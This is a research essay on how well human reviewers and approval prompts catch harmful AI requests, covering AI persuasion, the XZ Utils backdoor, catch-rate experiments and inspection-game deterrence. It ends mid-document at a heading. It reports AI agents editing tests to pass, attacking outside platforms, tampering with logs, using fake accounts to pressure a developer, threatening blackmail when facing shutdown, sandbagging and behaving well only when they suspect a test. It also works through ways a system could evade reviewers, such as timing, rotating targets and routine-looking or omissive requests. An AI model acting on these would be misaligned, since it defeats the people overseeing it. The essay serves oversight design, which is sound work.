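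Orchinik and Rand offer a possible reason for the difference. They chose political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they note that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. A suspicious person can think up an argument against a housing policy but can't work out from suspicion alone whether a disk is full. Many requests to a gatekeeper depend on facts like that.

The best of these results is also hard to apply to a human check. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's instructions because they had written them. If an AI system has a harmful aim that its developers did not intend, no such instructions exist, and the gatekeeper sees only the official purpose of the request. A general warning is still possible, and on these figures it might halve the system's influence. That is worth having, but half of a strong effect still leaves the gatekeeper open to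 persuasion.

### What observers add

An argument can also persuade people who only read it. In a second experiment with 903 people, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message written for each person. Belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a larger British study, with more than 42,000 participants, in which conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than static messages. The messages therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Tailoring arguments to the individual did little in that study, so an argument the system wrote for someone else may still persuade observers.

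Observers can check claims that the gatekeeper usually can't in the middle of a conversation. AI systems persuade mostly through factual claims, whether or not they are true, and someone who hears dozens of them in a quarter of an hour cannot check them. A colleague who reads the request that afternoon can check the three that matter. Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, unlike manipulation, which relies on deceit. A written request lets people other than the target inspect those reasons.

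This also suggests showing an observer a list of the proposed action and the claims behind it, rather than the full transcript, which contains most of the persuasion along with the information. The list is shorter and makes clear what needs checking. The claims themselves can still be persuasive, so the observer should check them against a source that the system does not control.

Adding readers helps, but less than it would if they judged independently. Suppose the gatekeeper has accepted a bad argument, and any other reader has a 70 percent chance of accepting it too. If three others judge it independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. But colleagues with the same training tend to accept the same arguments. Suppose everybody accepts half of the bad arguments, and each reader independently has a 40 percent chance of accepting any of the rest. The average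 acceptance rate is still 70 percent, but the chance that at least one of three readers objects falls to 47 percent, and no number of readers can raise it above 50 percent. A reader who knows something different, such as the engineer who runs the server, helps more than a fourth member of the same team.

Disclosure may also make people more willing to act. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign behind it more harshly and supported stronger penalties, even though the chatbot had still shifted their views. A gatekeeper whom the system has partly persuaded might likewise report how it argued, and that report could end a persistent adversary's attempts.

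The experiments support the use of observers only indirectly, because they measured people whom an AI was trying to persuade, with no one else watching. The case for observers depends on what they have time to check, so it fails if they don't check.

### XZ Utils

The attack on XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most Linux systems, shows what can happen when nobody is responsible for checking code that anyone can read. The attackers, who were apparently human, wanted control of the program. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it for years, largely alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements.

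In the spring of 2022, several accounts with little or no history complained on the project's public mailing list that work was too slow and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Over the following months he gave Jia Tan more and more authority. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor that would have let attackers run commands on certain Linux machines through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely.

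Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. By then the bad version had reached mostly test editions of Linux, so distributors could withdraw it before it spread widely.

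The messages pressuring Collin were public for almost two years before Freund's announcement. Afterward, people went back to the mailing list and soon picked out the suspicious accounts. Each complaint on its own had been weak evidence, because impatient users write to honest projects all the time. The pattern was stronger evidence, because accounts without a history all wanted a tired maintainer to share control, and one helpful newcomer was available to take it. To see that pattern, somebody had to read the messages together and ask who was sending them, and Collin was badly placed to do so because he was the target of the pressure.

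The attackers also relied on people not reading everything that was public. They hid the harmful code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the packages that Linux distributors download, not in the public source code, where developers usually look. In 2023 Jia Tan had asked OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that searches open-source software for bugs, to switch off one feature when testing XZ Utils. Jia Tan made the request publicly and gave a technical reason, and the service's maintainers accepted it. The change probably made the backdoor harder to detect.

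Openness still helped, since Freund could trace the delay through code and packages that anyone can download. But the first warning came from a slow login rather than from anyone reviewing Jia Tan's requests. A company that relies on openness can do better than the XZ project by assigning someone to read the requests and giving them time to do it.

### Requests that are true or look routine

Even a diligent observer will have trouble with a request that contains no lies. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that an AI could become superhumanly persuasive by honest means. It would look for actions that benefit both itself and the other person, then show that person true evidence of how they would benefit.

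Suppose a system proposes moving a company's backups to a provider that charges 40 percent less. The provider is reputable and the company would save money, so an observer who checks every claim in the request will find that they are all true. But the request leaves out that the system would be able to delete backups at the new provider, which it can't do at the old one.

Checking the claims in a request does not reveal what the system left out. A standard form can help by requiring the same information every time, such as who gains access, which safeguards change and how to undo the action. The system then has to mention the new power, leave a suspicious blank or write something false that an observer can check. But the form covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and an inventive system may find others.

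Routine requests are harder still, because they need almost no argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Part of that argument is that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The reviewers respond with two accidents in which one accepted change did enormous damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

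The changes at both companies looked like ordinary work. Neither company faced an adversary, and the people who let the changes through were not weighing a clever argument. A system that can do harm through such a change doesn't need to persuade anyone, and its one-line reason gives observers almost nothing to question. They would have to examine the change itself, which takes skill and time.

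## How often reviewers notice a harmful request

Most AI agents that run commands or send messages rely on their users to approve individual actions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agents they examined. In experiments published in 2026, users noticed harmful requests 5 to 76 percent of the time, depending on what they saw and how often they were asked for approval.

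### The Claude Code study

The largest experiment used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

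Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent, with a sampling error of about 2 points either way. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the commands through an automated check, a model that blocks actions it classes as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

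Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to justify making the automated check, rather than human approval, the default for most customers. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant confirmation does not keep people safe, but noted that the check still missed 11 percent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

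The testers were also working outside their own projects, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of their own work. But the testers could not switch the prompts off, while 25 percent of real interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. If harmful requests are equally common in all sessions, and users who see prompts catch 13.6 percent of them, users catch only about 10 percent overall.

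Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work, so they evidently do object when they have a real choice to make. Many of these rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than any danger.

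Anthropic also examined sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged for review, and a model graded the harm in each. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

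### Yan's simulated day

People caught far more in an experiment from the same month. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks. The other seven overreached, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

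Thirty-four of the participants had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreaching requests and denied the rest, about 60 percent. They denied only 6 percent of the necessary actions, so they were about ten times as likely to deny an overreaching request as a necessary action.

The catch rate varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. About a third approved each of the other five. Leaving out the phone call raises the average catch rate to 68 percent. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might want the call or $12 travel insurance.

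Another 35 participants first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests that were referred to them. This group stopped only 40 percent of the overreach overall. Before the simulated day, participants had also said whether an assistant should ever do certain things. When it later asked to do something they had answered "never" to, people in this group agreed 24 times out of 56. Participants reported feeling in control under every arrangement.

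### Why the rates differ

Differences in stakes probably explain little of the gap between 14 and 60 percent, because neither experiment put anything real at risk. Still, Yan's participants could imagine harm, such as the embarrassment of a stranger reading their messages, more easily than a tester working in a borrowed code project could.

The wording differed much more. Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, while coding agents usually show the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt did not make the effect of the command clear. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever that script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid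 answering hundreds of prompts.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to show people the consequences. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only this last step can't tell that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

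Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays. With a short description of the action, they caught 45 percent of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57 percent, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps raised it to 68 percent. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but put the combined consequence in one statement, and people who used it caught 76 percent. This last increase may be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for the difference includes zero. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 with the consequence statement, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 8 to 14 percent.

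| Experiment | What reviewers saw | Harmful share of requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during coding work | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description | Half | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Plain description with details | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Combined consequence | Half | 76% |

Harmful requests were also much rarer in the Claude Code study. For a tester who had answered 50 ordinary prompts before the dangerous one, harmful requests made up less than 2 percent of the total. In the other two experiments, they were common enough that someone who refused at random would often have been right. Harmful requests are probably even rarer in real use than in the Claude Code study.

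But people can also miss frequent attacks if nobody asks them to judge anything. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an AI agent that was compromised in every task. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6 percent of people had noticed a problem when the only warning was a notice at the start. The figure was 20 percent with a reminder beside every answer and 25 percent with an alert that interrupted the work. Technical experts did no better than others.

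The interruptions helped most where checking was easy. Detection rose from 6 to 40 percent for a cover letter, which people could read, but only from 8 to 15 percent for travel bookings, which they would have had to compare. This suggests a good approval prompt must interrupt people and give them something they can check quickly.

### Rare targets and tired reviewers

Psychologists have studied how rarity affects detection for two decades, mostly by asking people to find a target in a cluttered picture. In the best-known experiment, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists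 and 95 percent for baggage screeners.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets more often. People can miss a target because they cannot tell it from its surroundings, or because they demand more evidence before reporting it. Rarity had a large effect on how much evidence people demanded and no detectable effect on how well they could tell targets from their surroundings. Professionals showed about the same shift as novices. The average shift is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

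A rough calculation shows how much such a shift could affect approvals. Suppose reviewers judge how dangerous each request seems and refuse any that exceed a threshold. Suppose also that their judgments follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless requests and a higher one for harmful requests. Yan's participants refused 60 percent of overreaching (harmful) actions and 6 percent of necessary (harmless) ones, which puts the curves about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the same people raised their threshold until they refused only 1 percent of harmless requests, they would catch about 30 percent of harmful ones. If they refused only 1 harmless request in 1,000, they would catch about 10 percent. Equally perceptive people could therefore produce a catch rate like Yan's or one like Anthropic's, depending on how reluctant they are to refuse.

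Reviewers also get worse as a session goes on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this research to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who showed in 1948 that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch for them. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, the decline was clearest after half an hour of a two-hour watch, and later researchers found it within five minutes on some tasks.

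The fall from 17 to 5 percent in the Claude Code study looks like this kind of decline, but learned expectations could also explain it. Someone who has answered 50 harmless prompts is more tired and has also learned to expect harmless prompts. A break would help with the tiredness but would not change the expectation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving because they need to get on with their work.

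Planting test cases can change how often reviewers expect to find a target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared in only 10 percent of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 displays that contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one in kind. If this carries over to approvals, planting fake requests to delete files would make reviewers better at spotting deletions, but not necessarily at spotting a data leak.

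### Ten attempts instead of one

A low catch rate per request can still add up. If the reviewer catches each harmful request independently with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Over ten requests, the chance of at least one refusal is 77 percent if p is 13.6 percent and 40 percent if p is 5 percent. This helps only if the system needs many approvals and one refusal is enough to start an investigation. If p is 13.6 percent, a system that needs a single approval gets it on the first try 86 percent of the time.

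The assumption that catches are independent is also doubtful. If p falls evenly from 17 to 5 percent over the ten requests as the reviewer tires, the chance of at least one catch drops from 77 to 69 percent. A system that held back all ten until the reviewer had answered 50 prompts would face only a 40 percent chance of being caught at least once.

Differences between reviewers could matter much more. Each tester in the Claude Code study saw only one dangerous command, so 13.6 percent is the average catch rate across testers, and nobody knows how much the rate would vary between them if each saw ten. Suppose a quarter of reviewers catch 54 percent of harmful requests and the rest approve everything. The average is still about 13.6 percent. But if one randomly chosen reviewer sees ten harmful requests, the chance of catching at least one is only 25 percent, because three reviewers in four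 never refuse. Spreading the ten requests over ten randomly chosen reviewers raises that chance to 77 percent, which is a good reason to rotate reviewers.

A system could also learn from refusals. If a reviewer always refuses public posts but readily approves phone calls, the system could find a way to do more by phone.

None of these experiments tested a system that was trying to persuade its reviewer. Anthropic changed the text of a command and supplied no argument for it. Yan showed every participant the same neutral descriptions. Li and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance and left attacks that adapt to a particular user for future work. AI systems are persuasive in conversation, so reviewers working under the same conditions would probably catch fewer harmful requests than the rates above suggest if the system argued for them.

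### What a person adds to an automated check

The automated check in the Claude Code study missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six of those. If the testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught 13.6 percent of the 116, or about 16. The shortfall is unlikely to be chance. It probably arose because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software.

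Together, the person and the check caught 943 commands (89.6 percent), six more than the check alone (89.0 percent). That is a small gain for answering every prompt in a session. It could still be worthwhile if those six commands would have been disastrous, but the published figures do not break down the misses by severity.

These totals assume that either the person or the check can stop a command. If the person can overrule the check, a command is stopped only when both reject it, which happened 137 times, or 13 percent. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester had approved. Claude Code sometimes leaves the final decision to the user. It may ask for permission after a block, and it returns to ordinary prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. People would probably look harder at a command if they knew the check had just blocked it, so the real figure should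 be higher than 13 percent. For some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, Anthropic designed the check never to give approval, so users who want to go ahead have to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

Yan's experiment gives little support to the idea of letting software handle the easy cases and sending people only the doubtful ones, which would be fewer and more often harmful. For 44 participants, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that overreached. Although participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, they caught only 54 percent of the overreach, compared with 60 percent for people who judged every action. Filtering may help only over a longer period, since 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much.

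Adding a second reviewer does not reliably help. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second reader reduced the number of rare targets missed and another in which one did not.

### When one report protects everybody

A weak reviewer is more useful if their warning reaches other people. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied this in *Phishing in Organizations* with phishing emails, which are designed to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Over 15 months, a large company sent simulated phishing emails to 14,773 of its employees and gave them a button for reporting anything suspicious.

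Employees who used computers often and for varied work reported 22 percent of the simulated phishing emails, compared with 10 percent for those who rarely used computers and 8 percent for those who mainly used one specialised program. Employees who didn't report an email didn't necessarily fall for it, since many people just delete such emails. People can do much better when they know what to look for. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants who knew they were judging emails for phishing classified about three in four correctly.

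Employees reported the emails at rates of 8 to 22 percent, similar to the rates in the Claude Code study. These rates were enough here because an attacker usually sends the same email to many people, and one report lets the company remove it from every inbox. About 10 percent of the reports arrived within five minutes and at least 30 percent within half an hour. If 100 employees receive an email and decide independently whether to report it, the chance of at least one report is between 53 and 89 percent within five minutes, depending on their type of work, and at least 90 percent within half an hour.

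The employees reported at a steady rate for all 15 months, unlike testers whose catch rate collapsed within a single session. They probably kept it up because reporting was voluntary and rare. Nine in ten of those who reported anything did so six times or fewer. Reports were right 68 percent of the time. Software sorted most of them, which left the company's staff about 1.5 emails a day to examine. Six percent of those who fell for a simulated attack reported it immediately afterwards.

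When a user refuses a permission prompt, usually nobody else learns of it. Suppose an AI system makes the same harmful request to 100 users, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 99 percent. But if only one refusal in ten leads to a report, the chance that the company operating the system hears of the request is 39 percent. A reporting button next to the "deny" button would therefore be a simple improvement. It would help most with requests that are still on hold, and would help little against a system that makes a harmful request only once, to one person.

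## Whether the risk of being caught prevents attempts

A reviewer can prevent harm without refusing anything, because an AI system may never make a harmful request if it expects that the request will probably fail and leave it worse off. A catch rate does not measure this deterrence, since it covers only requests that were made.

### The deterrence threshold

Game theorists have studied imperfect checks since the Cold War. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, modelled an inspector who can make only a limited number of inspections in a fixed period, for example to check whether seismic events were secret nuclear tests. Such models are called inspection games, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey their later use in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection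 games in arms control*, describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour.

In the simplest case, a harmful request gains the system G if it succeeds and costs it L if the reviewer catches it, which happens with probability p. The attempt is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. It therefore stops being worthwhile when

L/G > (1 − p)/p.

At the 13.6 percent catch rate of the Claude Code study, the penalty for being caught would have to be 6.4 times the gain from success to deter the system. The ratio is 19 at the 5 percent rate of testers late in a session, and 0.7 at the 60 percent rate of Yan's participants. Deterring an overwhelming adversary that expects to fail once in a thousand attempts would require a ratio of 999, which hardly any penalty could reach.

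Doubling the chance of being caught (p) from 13.6 to 27.2 percent cuts the ratio of penalty to gain needed to deter an attempt from 6.4 to 2.7, so it deters more than doubling the penalty would. Ozer and Nti (2026) note in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* that research on human offenders also suggests the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity.

Deterrence depends on how likely the system believes it is to be caught. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes an experiment in which the true chance of getting caught ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers instructed one AI agent to put the risk above 90 percent, a belief that makes deception look irrational whatever the true risk. A company could try to deter its systems by exaggerating how effective its checks are, but the bluff may not last, because Anthropic has published the 13.6 percent figure and future systems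 may well learn it in training.

### When reviewers stop looking

When deterrence works, it can weaken the reviews it depends on. For example, a careful review might cost $5 of an employee's time and catch 60 percent of harmful requests, with each catch saving $10,000. If a manager counts only catches, the reviews are worth their cost when more than about 1 request in 1,200 is harmful. A deterred system makes fewer harmful requests than that, so the manager cuts the reviews, and attempts become worthwhile again. Reviewers may also become less careful on their own, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

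Reviewers can deter attempts by committing to a level of checking and keeping to it even when they find nothing. The mathematician Bernhard von Stengel has described how an inspector who does this can induce legal behaviour, but only "as long as inspections remain". A reviewer may have time to read only one of two requests carefully. If they always read the first, the second is unguarded. Choosing at random gives each request a 50 percent chance of careful review, but only if the system cannot tell which one the reviewer chose. If it sees the reviewer study the first request, it can make a harmful second one without risking careful review.

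Reviewers also have to choose between checking every request briefly and checking a few carefully. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses this choice for an inspector with two countries to watch. If each extra hour of inspection adds more to the chance of detection than the last, the inspector should concentrate on one country chosen at random. If each extra hour adds less, the inspector should cover both. Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes for ten requests, and that a three-minute look catches 5 percent of harmful requests while a 15-minute review catches 75 percent. Carefully reviewing two requests chosen at random gives each harmful request a 15 percent risk of detection, compared with 5 percent if the reviewer looks briefly at all ten. This lowers the required L/G from 19 to 5.7.

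### What getting caught costs an AI system

An operator can shut a system down, retrain it or take away its access, but these are penalties only if the system has aims beyond its current task. A system that is trying only to finish that task has nothing else to lose, so if it could not have finished honestly, it loses nothing by trying to cheat. L is the difference between what the system would have kept by behaving well and what it has left after getting caught. If the system expects its operator to replace it next week, L may be close to zero.

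Most refusals have even milder consequences. When a user denies a permission request, a coding agent can usually ask for something similar a minute later. Let r again be the chance that a refusal leads someone to end the campaign, and let L be the system's loss when that happens. If the system can retry after all other refusals, the required ratio of L to G becomes (1 − p)/(pr). With p at 13.6 percent and r at 0.1, L has to be 64 times G, compared with 6.4 times if every refusal ended the campaign. Following up twice as many refusals halves the ratio needed for deterrence, and may be easier than making tired reviewers twice as observant.

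### Whether current systems respond to an auditor

To test deterrence directly, Ozer and Nti gave AI agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so an honest solution could not pass them all. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the tests or violated the specification to pass the contradictory one. In half the runs, they also told the agent that a human auditor would review every file change afterwards.

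| Model | Cheated, no auditor mentioned | Cheated, auditor mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The auditor partly deterred two models and made no clear difference to three others. These results are provisional. In the analysis the researchers had committed to beforehand, which left out Kimi and Gemini, the auditor lowered the odds of cheating by about 40 percent, but the 95 percent interval ran from a 65 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase.

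The models' stated reasons poorly predicted which of them an auditor would deter. GPT-5.6 responded to the auditor, but when it turned down shortcuts in hypothetical dilemmas, it gave moral reasons 88 times out of 100 and never relied on the risk of getting caught. DeepSeek and Qwen, which did not respond to the auditor, relied mainly on that risk or on damage to their standing in 17 and 36 refusals, respectively.

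In 35 percent of the runs with cheating, the agent considered in its reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Kimi did so most often, in 72 percent of its cheating runs. But it also explained the conflict clearly to the user in 70 of those 83 runs, so an agent that thinks about detection is evidently not always planning to avoid it.

The auditor message did not mention any penalty, so the experiment does not show what a larger L would do. A sentence saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable worked far better. With it, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further runs. The sentence reduced G in the threshold, because an agent that can succeed by reporting a problem has little to gain from hiding it. Stating the rules also reduced attempts by Anthropic's models to use resources outside their permitted environment in a test,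 according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). A company should probably try clear rules before threats, although rules would do little against a system that already knows its aim is forbidden.

### Reckless systems and attacks on the check

The threshold applies to an adversary that weighs risks and rewards before acting. Some systems instead pursue a task recklessly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports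 that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The XZ Utils attackers had put similar pressure on Lasse Collin.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. If a system treats the people who might catch it as simulated, it will reason as if L were zero, and a higher catch rate will not deter it. Other systems may not weigh the risk at all. Every model that UK AISI tested for cheating attempted it, often without reasoning about it in its written thoughts.

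Expecting a check can even provoke an attack. In the same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found one another on an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Graber (2026) explains in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* that the agents could already produce correct answers by cheating. But they believed that the scoring software would check how they had found the answers, so they went looking for information about the software. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent days trying to trick the software into accepting their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs, although the software did not check for cheating.

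In Graber's model, an agent attacks only if its belief in the check, multiplied by its ability to alter the evidence, exceeds the risk it perceives in attacking. Attacks can stop abruptly as that perceived risk rises. In one set of simulations, all the agents attacked when it was 0.5, and none did when it was 1 or more. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until a week after the message board had gone quiet. Graber points out that agents who watch others attack for days without consequence would lower their estimate of the risk, so deterrence wears off unless some attackers are actually caught and other agents see it.

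### Good behaviour under observation

Some newer models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

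Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in a scenario where it faced shutdown. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that it sometimes did when Anthropic researchers switched off the internal patterns associated with recognising a test.

Suspicion of being tested is now common among AI models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model may consider this without acting on it, but in Anthropic's own audits, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*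 (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

A system that suspects observation everywhere may behave well everywhere, including in real work, but its good record is then weaker evidence about what it would do unobserved. Consider a system that misbehaves in 30 percent of cases when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, it has a 30 percent chance of passing 100 tests without a fault, so 100 clean tests give a likelihood ratio of only about 3 in favor of a trustworthy system over this one. If it never suspected a test, it would have only a 3 percent chance of passing ten.

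Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used off-limits credentials or files in 3.1 percent of sandbox scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. The drop may reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree along similar lines about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better.

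Approval requests make the problem worse because the system knows exactly which actions a person will review. Good behaviour on those actions is poor evidence about actions that need no approval, just as clean inspections of Iraq's declared nuclear sites were poor evidence about its undeclared ones. Unannounced checks on ordinary work would give the system a reason to behave well when it doesn't need approval too.

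### Waiting for better odds

A deterred system may still have the same aim, and its odds may improve. An attempt becomes worthwhile when p, the chance of being caught, falls below G/(G + L), which is 25 percent if L is three times G. If the catch rate is 60 percent today and halves every year as the system becomes more persuasive, deterrence lasts about 15 months. Raising L to nine times G extends this to about 31 months.

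If the system waits, its operator may retrain or replace it before it makes an attempt. A system due for replacement in six months cannot wait 15 months for better odds. As the date approaches, the system also has less to lose (L shrinks), so an attempt may become worthwhile even at today's catch rate. An operator who relies on deterrence should therefore check most carefully just before replacing a system.

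A patient system could also lower its chance of being caught. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, writes that Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that a model might deliberately do worse in tests to get deployed or to face less monitoring. Managers could also decide, after months of harmless requests from the system, that they can spend less on review.

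Delaying attempts is still valuable if people use the time to improve their checks faster than AI systems learn to get past them, but recent evidence is discouraging. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's misbehaviour. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

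## What attempts leave behind, and whether anyone acts on it

An attempt that gets past a gatekeeper can still help the defenders if it leaves evidence that lets them stop the next one. Saltzer and Schroeder's compromise recording relies on this. But a record does nothing by itself. An attempt becomes useful evidence only if five things happen:

1. Something records the attempt.
2. The record is complete, and the system cannot alter or delete it.
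3. Someone reads it.
4. That person recognises what it means.
5. They, or someone they tell, have the power and the will to act.

An attempt leads to action only if all five of these steps succeed. Suppose they succeed 95, 90, 90, 30 and 80 percent of the time, independently. The chance that an attempt leads to action is 18 percent. Perfect record-keeping would make the first two steps certain and raise that chance to 22 percent. Doubling the chance that readers recognise what they see would instead raise it to 37 percent.

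### The break-in at Hugging Face

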